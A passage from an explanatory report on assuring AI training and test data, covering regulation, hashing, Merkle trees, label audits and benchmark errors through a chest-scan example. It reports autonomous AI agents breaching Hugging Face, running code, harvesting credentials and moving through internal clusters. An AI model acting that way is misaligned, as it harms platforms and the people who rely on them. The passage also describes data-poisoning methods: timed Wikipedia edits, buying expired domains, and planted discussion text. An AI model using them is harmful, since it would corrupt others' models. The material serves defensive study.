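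Severity is less clear. The SCSC counts a single death as major and several deaths as catastrophic, which gives DSAL3 or DSAL4. One patient dying while waiting would be major, but a model that has learned a wrong rule will apply it to every similar patient, and none of the five characteristics measures how often the harm recurs. Counting the resulting deaths together is more sensible, so the supplier's scans should get DSAL4.

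The result depends on judgement. Because the lowest rating sets the level, the company could call delay a "lengthy and indirect" route to harm, rate directness as low, count only one death and arrive at DSAL2. The SCSC concedes that taking the lowest rating may seem unintuitive, and it tells engineers to use only the characteristics that apply. An independent reviewer should therefore see the reasons for each rating as well as the final level.

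The SCSC asks engineers to consider whether software could damage the data's safety properties without anybody noticing. A script that converts the supplier's scans could do this, so it needs a software assurance level that matches the scans' DSAL4. A strong checksum around each file can reduce the assurance required, but it can't show whether the script converted the scans correctly.

### Binding law

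Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to high-risk systems. The chest-scan classifier would almost certainly count as high-risk, because European law already requires an outside body to assess such diagnostic software.

Article 10 of the Act requires a provider to manage its training, validation and testing data. This includes considering the data's origin, labelling, cleaning, possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 covers deliberate alteration, requiring the provider, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. Neither article expressly requires a provider to set a baseline or keep hashes.

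Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the company has until August 2028. A system already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly.

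Whether Article 10 applies to AI inside other products can depend on whether the AI is a "safety component". The Omnibus recitals tie a safety function to the provider's intended purpose and exclude systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance, so a provider's own description of its product can affect this classification. The Omnibus also lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

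Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to document the model for companies that build on it. It does not require the training data to be correct.

Aviation keeps its own rules, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, detailed civil aviation rules on AI safety components will have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing "learning assurance", a planned set of activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the learning process. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to set requirements for the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness and representativeness. It also asks them to trace the data through every processing step and protect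 it from corruption in storage and transmission. The concept paper is guidance, though EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence for their guides to good manufacturing practice for medicines. The guides are not statutes, but manufacturers have a legal duty to follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors use the guides to judge whether they do. The draft is unusually strict about the data for the final test. Under the draft, manufacturers should verify the labels, restrict and log access to the data, and keep people who have seen the data from training the model, or at least from training it alone. For critical uses, the draft permits only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, which rules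 out generative AI.

### Voluntary guidance

In May 2025 the American agencies CISA and NSA, with the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, which concentrates on keeping data unaltered. Its advice includes recording provenance, checking hashes, digitally signing each trusted revision, controlling access and watching for drift in the data, but these measures would not correct a wrong label.

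The safety and quality standards have a wider scope. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, sets out a life cycle for data sets, from requirements to maintenance, and includes safety analysis of the data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality provides terms, measures and management processes. The measures include accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, but each organisation has to decide what score is good enough. For medical devices, ISO has guidance on applying its risk management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. The guidance covers data management, bias and information security without changing the standard's requirements.

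In *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), the European standards body ETSI surveyed how organisations obtain and share training data and looked for gaps in existing ways of protecting its integrity. The report informs standards but sets no requirements of its own.

### Conflicts and gaps

"Test data" does not mean the same thing in all of these instruments. The AI Act and the draft Annex 22 use the term for data used in the final check, which the Club calls verification. A manager who reads Annex 22 with the Club's vocabulary could restrict access to the wrong data set and leave the 10,000 verification scans open to the developers. Annex 22 also rules out the overlap between data sets that the Club allows, and this stricter rule is better for a safety claim.

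The Club expects developers to keep raw data available, but the AI Act can require them to delete personal data. In the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the development of new systems, developers may reuse personal data for certain purposes in the public interest. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must delete those data when they leave the sandbox or the retention period ends. They must keep a detailed description of the training and testing, which helps, but once a scan has been deleted, nobody can re-examine it to settle a disputed label.

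Web-scale corpora, the huge collections of text used to train language models, fit these requirements badly. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. The meaning of "free of errors" is also unclear. The training label is the next word of the document, so a false sentence copied exactly from a website contains no wrong labels. Developers can't simply remove every falsehood, since a model may need training text about conspiracy theories to recognise them. Article 10 offers little help, because it applies to high-risk systems and does not specify how far a provider must investigate the data behind somebody else's general-purpose model. CISA and its partners recommend publishing hashes with collections that consist of web links, but hashes only help to detect pages that have changed.

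Even a complete provenance record may show little about whether data written by another model is correct. The company could record which model labelled a scan, with which prompt and on which day, but the label would still be a guess that no radiologist had checked. The draft Annex 22 discourages manufacturers from using generative AI to create test data or labels and calls for a justification of any exception. The European Commission's template for the Article 53 summary covers synthetic data that providers made or commissioned, but it can't account for model-written pages that a web crawler collects without anybody knowing.

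Pretrained models with undisclosed data are the most serious gap. The Club wants the assurance argument to discuss the pretrained network, and CISA and its partners want buyers to seek assurances from its provider, but neither can compel the provider to respond. Article 53 requires some disclosure through a public summary. The company may learn from the summary which kinds of source were used to train the model, but can't use it to inspect a particular image or label.

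Under Principle 3, a company that can't show what is in its data has to defend the system against those data. When engineers can't assure data from a third party, the SCSC suggests adding checks to the software, such as rejecting values outside the permitted range. Such a check would catch an altitude of minus 9,000 metres but not a scan wrongly marked "routine", because "routine" is a valid output. The chest-scan company would need a defence that does not rely on the model, such as a rule that a radiologist reads every scan marked "routine" within four hours. That would limit the delay, although four hours may be too long for a patient with a collapsed lung.

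## Showing that data have not been altered

Proving that nobody has changed a file is easier than proving that its contents are true. Forensic examiners have a routine for showing that a file is unchanged, and the chest-scan company can adopt most of it.

### The forensic procedure, applied to scans

SWGDE's procedure calls for a hash during copying and another before analysis, with an optional third at the end. A mismatch before analysis suggests a fault in the copying, and a mismatch that appears only at the end suggests that the fault arose during the examination.

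Examiners also keep a chain of custody, a dated record of who held the data, where they were kept and how they were moved. SWGDE's guidance on imagery gives the example of a video emailed to an agency. The agency's server logs the date, time, file name and hash, and the recipient digitally signs the log to take custody. A technician then downloads a working copy, checks its hash and makes 13 enhanced stills, which go back to the server with their own hashes and another signature in the log. If a hash later fails to match, examiners can use the log to see who had the file and when.

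For the 200,000 scans, the equivalent steps would be:

1. Each hospital, and the supplier, hashes its scans before sending them and signs the list of hashes.
2. The company hashes the scans on arrival and compares the values with the signed lists.
3. The company writes a manifest, a file with one line per scan that gives the scan's identifier, hash, label and place in the training or test set. A named person signs the manifest, which becomes the baseline.
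4. The training program hashes the scans and labels as it loads them, and stops if anything differs from the manifest.
5. When training ends, the company repeats the comparison and stores the manifest's own hash with the finished model. (This records which scans the company claims to have used. Proving the claim is a separate problem.)

The hospitals should hash the data before sending them, because a hash made from a bad copy will match that copy and cannot reveal the error. SWGDE advises hashing both before and after copying, but one of its examples seems to ignore this. In the example, a laboratory copies the pictures from a photographer's memory card to two CDs, generates hashes, apparently from the CDs, and wipes the card. If the CD writer corrupted a picture, checking the picture against its hash would not detect the damage.

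The manifest includes the labels because companies often keep them in a separate table. If the company hashed only the images, a script could shift every label down by one row without changing any hash.

The check at load time has to cover the bytes that reach the model. If one program checks the scans in the evening and another opens them the next morning, an intruder could swap them overnight. At 10 MB per scan and 500 MB per second, hashing the whole set takes about 67 minutes, which is too little time to justify skipping the check. A more serious weakness is that anyone who can edit the training program can delete the check, so the company has to protect the program as well.

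Version control software such as Git automates some of the checks for altered data. Git identifies each saved version by a hash that depends on every file in it and on the previous version. If somebody changes a label in version 3, the identifiers of version 3 and all later versions change, so anyone who recorded the identifier of version 7 can detect the change. Many Git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function; in 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Developers usually store very large files outside Git and keep only their SHA-256 hashes inside it.

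### Merkle trees

A hospital may want to confirm that the company's latest version of the data contains the corrected label for one of its patients. With a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes of hashes, the hospital can check this using a few hundred bytes, without having to receive 200,000 lines about other people.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes a Merkle tree for about 9,600 recordings of traffic. The hash for each record is

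SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of the processed version),

where ‖ means joining items end to end. The chest-scan company could do the same for its scans. It would then join the record hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which halves their number, and repeat this until a single hash remained, called the root. The levels of the tree would contain 200,000 hashes, then 100,000, then 50,000, and so on down to 4, 2 and 1, rounding up after an odd number. Reaching the root takes 18 rounds, because 2¹⁷ is only 131,072 and 2¹⁸ is 262,144.

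If somebody changes the label of one scan from "urgent" to "routine", the hash of that record changes, as does the hash of the pair it belongs to, and so on through all 18 rounds to the root. A single signature on the root therefore protects every scan and every label. The signature also exposes selective deletion. If somebody removes the 3,000 urgent scans that show pacemakers, the root changes even though every remaining file still matches its own hash.

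To prove that a record belongs to the set, the company sends the hospital the 18 hashes that the record's branch is paired with, one from each round, which total 576 bytes. The hospital hashes its own copy of the record, combines the result with those 18 hashes in order and compares the outcome with the signed root. An engineer can also use the tree to find a single altered record in 18 steps, by comparing two versions from the root down and following the branch that differs.

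When a level has an odd number of hashes, some programs pair the last one with itself. With 200,000 scans, this first happens at the level with 3,125 hashes, each covering 64 scans, so a set in which the last 64 scans appear twice would have the same root as the original. Early Bitcoin software had this flaw. The company can guard against it by signing the number of records together with the root.

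Dahme's training program checks the root before it loads any data and aborts on a mismatch. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in a log that nobody can edit and signing it with a method designed to resist quantum computers. Otherwise, in ten years' time, somebody who has learned to forge today's signatures could invent a false history for a data set that is still in use.

### Checksums and aviation's integrity levels

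A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a common type of checksum. A 32-bit CRC has 2³² possible values, so the chance that it misses random corruption is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Even if a failing disk scrambled all 200,000 scans, the chance of missing even one would be about 1 in 21,000.

Aviation has used figures of this kind as requirements. Older editions of Annex 15 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for aeronautical information, set integrity levels of 1 × 10⁻⁸ for critical data (such as the position of a runway threshold), 1 × 10⁻⁵ for essential data and 1 × 10⁻³ for routine data. They called for a 32-bit CRC on critical data and a 24-bit CRC on essential data. Both codes more than meet the required level, but only for damage in storage or transmission. An error rate of one in 100 million is hard to demonstrate for a surveyor measuring a runway or a clerk typing in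 coordinates. Later editions keep the three classes but no longer give numerical levels.

These probabilities assume random changes, so they do not apply to an attacker. The arithmetic of a CRC is so simple that an attacker can edit a scan and then adjust four bytes to restore the original CRC. Matching a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible. The company still has to sign the recorded hashes or keep a copy out of the attacker's reach.

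### Authorised changes

The company also has to make legitimate changes to its data. Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model lets only certified procedures change protected data. The system enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure adds an entry to a permanent log. A separate procedure checks that the data are in a valid state, and data from outside remain untrusted until a certified procedure accepts them.

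In the chest-scan example, the company might want to correct 900 labels in version 7. One radiologist lists each scan with its old label, its new label and a reason, and another approves the list. The relabelling script rejects any line whose old label does not match version 7, applies the rest and writes version 8 with a new manifest. The verification procedure confirms that version 8 still has 200,000 scans, that every changed label is on the approved list and that no image has changed. Version 7 stays in storage.

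Cleaning needs a different verification procedure, because deleting scans can distort the collection even if each deletion looks reasonable. When the company drops 6,000 blurred scans, the procedure should include counting them by hospital and by label, which would show that most came from one hospital's sickest patients.

If a script always produces the same output from the same input, a colleague can run it on version 7 and should get exactly the root of version 8. A script that adds randomly rotated copies needs a recorded random seed. Even then, a newer library may round a few pixels differently and change the hashes, so the log should also name the library versions.

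Under these rules, the data manager who relabelled 4,000 urgent scans to reduce false alarms would have needed a colleague's approval. But a colleague who approves 4,000 label changes in one afternoon has probably not looked at the scans, and two people who are both tired of false alarms could agree on the same bad change. The verification procedure would not stop them either, because it can confirm that somebody approved a label but not that the label is correct, for example that a scan labelled as a collapsed lung shows one.

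### Tampering before the baseline

NIST describes integrity authentication as obtaining assurance that data have not been modified since somebody created an authentication code or digital signature for them. A matching hash doesn't show whether the data were changed before the hash was created. The agency's hash of the emailed video covers only the period after the server logged the file, so the sender could have edited the video the day before.

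Dahme's proposal has this limit. Dahme considers attackers that include a compromised labelling company, but builds the Merkle tree only after labelling. If the company labels trucks as cars before delivery, the signature will protect the false labels too. Dahme is therefore wrong to present signed and hashed data as the only reliable defence. The same paper also describes a simple check of accuracy for each vehicle type, which Dahme credits with catching false labels.

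An attacker can time an edit so that it enters the data before the baseline is set. Developers often train language models on snapshots of Wikipedia because Wikipedia does not allow them to crawl the live site. Volunteers remove much of the vandalism on the live site within minutes, but any vandalism captured in a snapshot stays there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that the snapshot software visited articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. They could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article, so an attacker could make an edit just beforehand.

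Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records that 6.5% of malicious edits timed just before the English Wikipedia snapshot would have been included in it. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Any edit that got in would be part of the baseline, so every later hash would match. A better defence here is to delay the snapshot's release. They estimate that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it.

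Attackers can also plant text where nobody is likely to remove it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how attackers could use public discussion pages to get text into the pretraining data of language models. Its method, HALFLIFE, measures whether planted text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Hashing the finished collection would not reveal any text that survived, because the hash would be computed with that text already included.

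### Data sets distributed as web addresses

Some of the largest image collections had no baseline for their images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Its makers published addresses because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the makers looked at them, and the owner of a website can replace an image at any time without changing the list.

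The domain may also have a new owner, because anyone can buy a domain name that has expired after its owner stopped paying for it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a smaller collection called LAION-400M, for $60. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because a collection's makers and its users see different contents at the same address. New collections were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

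To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten data sets and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a data set only if it requested at least 90% of that set's images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that set. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned only an error message. The attack was therefore cheap and practical. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used it. In a collection called CC3M, one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

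Publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image with its address lets the download program discard any image that has changed. Before the study by Carlini and colleagues, only two of the ten data sets had such hashes, and most of the programs used to download them ignored the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more data sets, including four from LAION, got hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three large collections released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

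Strict hash checks can reject a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million images of CC3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably undergone harmless changes, such as resizing, yet a strict check would reject them all. There is also no reason to expect the remaining third to be typical of the original collection. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match such a hash.

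Developers still publish some datasets as lists of addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B in the same format. It recounts how LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 its developers released a version without the links to the detected material. Hashes published with the addresses would not have exposed this material, because illegal images that nobody had altered would have matched them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes the purchase of expired domains as a risk and urges organisations to keep checking where their data come from.

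### Signed provenance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group best known for Content Credentials, signed labels that record how a photograph or video was made. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these labels to data sets, software and models. A credential contains a file's hash and can list the "ingredients" used to make the file. For example, the credential of a fine-tuned model would name the original model and the extra training data. Developers can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and give each one a credential that names the previous checkpoint and the data set. A buyer could then follow the credentials back from the finished model.

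C2PA also recommends credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets, since an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data are divided or the order in which they are used in training. Most data set files cannot hold an embedded credential, so it goes in a separate file, which people can easily leave behind when they copy the data. One sample record in the guidance sets a poor example by labelling a hash as SHA-1, which is no longer considered secure. More fundamentally, a signature identifies who made the claims but does not show that they are complete. If the company signs a credential that leaves out the supplier's 50,000 scans, the signature will still be valid.

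CISA and its partners recommend signing each trusted revision of a data set. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), they also want data set and model providers to formally certify that their data are free from compromise. CPO Magazine reports that CISA and its partners recommend content credentials and name split-view poisoning as a known method of attack.

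Adoption of signing is harder to judge, because there seem to be no reliable figures for how many public models or data sets had signatures in 2026. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue. But signing is mostly voluntary, and the history of image hashes suggests that many users will not check signatures even where they exist.

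### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data sets, so a successful attack on it could affect thousands of other organisations. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents when it published the disclosure, but later accounts connect the incident with OpenAI.

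The agents got in through a malicious data set that exploited two faults in Hugging Face's data-processing software. One was in a loader that could run code supplied with a data set, and the other was in the handling of configuration files. The faults let the agents run their own code on one of the company's machines, where they collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. A user should therefore check the signature on a data set before opening it, but a valid signature doesn't protect the user if the publisher is malicious.

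Hugging Face reported that the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal data sets and to several credentials. It said that it had "verified clean" its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages. For public models, data sets and Spaces (applications that it hosts), it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". A finding of no evidence is weaker than verification, because its value depends on how much the investigators could see. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used similar "no evidence" wording for both the public content and the broader software supply chain. Hugging Face's disclosure also left open whether the agents had changed any of the internal data sets.

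More detail followed, mostly from Hugging Face, the victim. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' accounts at the end of July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change or package in what it had shipped, and no sign that the agents had written to a database from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these "bounded findings". Finding no malicious package does not prove that the agents could not have published one, and the database finding covers only the machines examined.

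As SWGDE advises for outside storage, the customer needs a way to demonstrate integrity that does not depend on the vendor. A company that recorded a model's hash in June can download the same version again and compare hashes to see whether that file has changed. If it first downloaded the model in late July, it has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, unless the model's publisher signed the file or posted its hash somewhere else before the attack.

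## Showing that data are correct and representative

To find wrong labels or missing groups of patients, engineers have to compare the data with the patients and with the conditions in which hospitals will use the classifier. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal these faults.

### The four data requirements

Guidance on machine-learning assurance often requires data to have four properties: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) defined these properties in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, built them into a method for writing the safety case of a learned component. Developers who follow this method write down the data requirements, justify them and record any shortfall.

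| Requirement | What it covers | A breach in the chest-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the setting of use | Scans from a machine that none of the hospitals owns |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the range of conditions and their combinations | No scans of children |
| Balance | The relative numbers of each class or feature | Nine men for every woman |
| Accuracy | Errors in measurement, recording and labelling | An overlooked tumour labelled "routine" |

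Accuracy corresponds to "correct", and the other three together correspond to "representative". The match is inexact because Ashmore and colleagues also put configuration management, which keeps data unaltered, under accuracy.

Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. Balance depends only on the numbers within the dataset, while completeness depends on how the dataset compares with the world. A dataset with 100,000 urgent and 100,000 routine scans is balanced by class, but no hospital has that mix of patients. Completeness also covers misleading combinations of features. If every urgent scan came from a portable scanner, the dataset would contain scans from fixed scanners, but none of them would be urgent.

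Data can be correct without being representative. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Every record could be accurate and the model might still work badly for women. Data can also be representative but incorrect. If a company draws scans at random from every hospital that will use its classifier, and a clerk then mistypes 5% of the labels, the dataset has the right mix of patients but some of its labels are wrong.

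Making data more correct can make them less representative. If a company deletes every scan on which two radiologists disagree, the remaining labels will be more reliable. But the training and test sets will both lack the difficult cases, so the model will score better in testing than it performs in use.

### Checking labels

The simplest check on a label is a second opinion. In double labelling, two radiologists label each scan without seeing each other's answers, and the company examines the scans on which they differ. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleadingly high. If each calls 10% of scans urgent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

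κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two radiologists agree on 95% of scans, κ is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. Perfect agreement would give 1.

Double labelling cannot reveal a mistake that both labellers make. Suppose each of two radiologists misses 5% of the urgent scans. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. But if 4% of urgent scans show tumours too faint for either of them to see, both miss at least 4%, and the second opinion removes only about a fifth of the errors.

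When experts label the same case differently, a majority vote is a quick way to choose a label, but it discards a subtle finding that only one of them noticed. In adjudication, the experts examine the disputed case again and settle it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists first voted and later adjudicated. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers used the adjudicated labels.

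A second reading of all 200,000 scans would take about two more working years, so companies also use software to choose which labels to check. In confident learning, a model predicts labels for data it was not trained on, and the software lists the items with labels to which the model assigns a low probability. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) makes this a step in an assurance case for a traffic-sign classifier. People check the listed labels, and a computational notebook records the versions of the data and model alongside the conclusion, so an outside assessor can repeat the search.

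### What a clean audit leaves open

Searching for errors removes some of them but doesn't show how many remain. To estimate that, the company needs a random sample. Suppose an independent radiologist checks 3,000 labels chosen at random and finds no errors. If a share *q* of all labels is wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

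The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of its labels are wrong, or about 200 of the 200,000. When a sample of *n* labels contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A single error in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or roughly 320 labels. To lower the bound to 20 labels, the radiologist would have to check about 28,000 and find no errors.

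The 200 labels need not be spread evenly. If 5% of the patients have pacemakers, the sample contains about 150 of their scans, and a clean result on 150 scans only bounds the error rate for those patients at about 2%. All 200 wrong labels could be theirs. The company can fix this by sampling each important group separately, at the cost of a larger audit. (An attacker who picks a few labels to change can exploit the same weakness.)

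The calculation also assumes that the radiologist recognises every wrong label. If she catches 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 250 labels. If she trained in the same department as the original labellers and makes some of the same mistakes, the sample gives no bound on those mistakes.

### Label errors in well-known data sets

Researchers who check widely used data sets usually find error rates far above 0.1%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs that developers use to compare image classifiers. Two earlier teams had relabelled the photographs by different methods. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the photographs according to the first team's labels, and for 15.7% according to the second's. The two teams reached the same verdict on the original label for only 86% of the photographs, so a reported error rate depends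 partly on who decides what counts as an error.

Guo then looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 of a group of classifiers got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label. A company could use this to find errors cheaply, by asking people to check whatever every model fails on. But it would miss most of them. Guo relates the quantities by

θ = π*c*/*f*,

where θ is the error rate among the selected images, π the error rate in the whole set, *f* the share of images selected and *c* the share of all wrong labels that the selection catches. With θ = 0.61, π = 0.111 and *f* = 0.038, *c* is about 0.21. Nearly four-fifths of the wrong labels are on images that at least one classifier "got right".

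Benchmark builders have often kept the images that models fail on because they believed the images were difficult. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Another, ImageNet-A, had a label error rate of about 10%, no worse than ImageNet itself. This may be partly because its makers had people select clear pictures from those the models had failed on.

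*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) is the most thorough of the recent audits. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Seven undergraduates inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong in some way. No category fit 5.2% of the pages, a different category fit 3.8%, and more than one category fit 1.5%.

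Error rates vary widely around the average, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many of the errors also follow a pattern. Of the documents wrongly labeled as letters that Larson and Leach could relabel, 84% were memos. The dataset's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and even they found the line between letters and memos unclear.

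Larson and Leach show why automated searches fail on errors like these. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to label such memos "letter", so it does not flag them as errors. The collection also contains placeholder pages for images that are not available online, and most of these pages are labelled "advertisement". Each of 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements. The chest-scan company would have the same problem if the supplier's staff consistently used "urgent" in their own sense.

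The audit also tested how well sampling estimates the error rate. From a sample of 16,000 training pages, the same researchers had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1%, or 9.8% including pages with more than one valid label. The full review found 9.0% and 10.4%. The differences are small but larger than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people notice some patterns only after seeing a great many pages, so even a mathematically sound sample can underestimate the error rate.

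Checking existing labels cannot reveal objects that have no label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) re-annotated four image collections that label objects with boxes. Workers first marked every possible object, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The new annotations had 40% more objects than the originals in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 60% more in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Boxes with the wrong class were rare in comparison. An engineer who sampled 3,000 of the original boxes and found them all correct would still not know whether any pedestrians had no box.

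Some of the difference comes from convention, because KITTI's makers deliberately excluded some regions from the count. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger objects on which at least 80% of the judgements agreed, the number missing from KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961. That is still 2.4% of KITTI's original total, and a car's failure to detect these objects would be the hardest for a driver to excuse.

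Penquitt and colleagues kept the spread of opinions as a "soft label" instead of forcing a single answer. If 7 of 11 people call a figure beside a bicycle a pedestrian, the label is 64% pedestrian. They also found that people tended to accept a suggested class, though not in every collection. The company would therefore be unwise to show its radiologists the model's answer before they give their own. Software for finding label errors had done well on artificial mistakes but did poorly on the real ones.

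Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, produced the first of the two ImageNet relabellings that Guo used. They argue that nobody can finish relabelling in one pass, because people find errors and unclear definitions only as they annotate. On the corrected labels, the accuracy of models trained in the usual way rose by up to 1.2%, while that of multimodal language models rose by 5–6%. A plausible explanation is that the first group had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes during training, so fewer of their correct answers had been marked wrong under the original labels.

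### Errors in test data

An error in test data can be worse than one in training data because it corrupts the evidence for the model's safety. The damage is greatest for rare conditions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 verification scans are truly urgent, and labellers mistakenly marked 1% of the 9,500 routine scans "urgent". The set then has 595 scans labelled urgent. A perfect model would flag only the 500 truly urgent scans, so its measured sensitivity (the share of urgent scans it catches) would be 84%.

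Errors of this kind make a model look less capable than it is. That is unsafe when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though it seems safe enough for a diagnostic tool. OpenAI, for example, uses coding tests to judge the risks of new models. One of these was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model proposes repairs for 500 problems in real software without seeing the tests that determine whether the repairs work. Three experts vetted each problem in 2024.

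OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail that the problem description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

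The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Guo's results suggest that such a selection will contain many faulty items. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. The engineers also found many more tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Overly strict tests understate a model's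 ability and lax ones overstate it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Even experts who write and check the answers make frequent mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. A month later, after people had gone through the set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

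These audits also show that checking is getting easier. OpenAI attributes this to better models, which can now run tests and read surrounding code. However, a model used to check another model's test may miss errors if both have learned the same wrong answer.

### Test items in the training data

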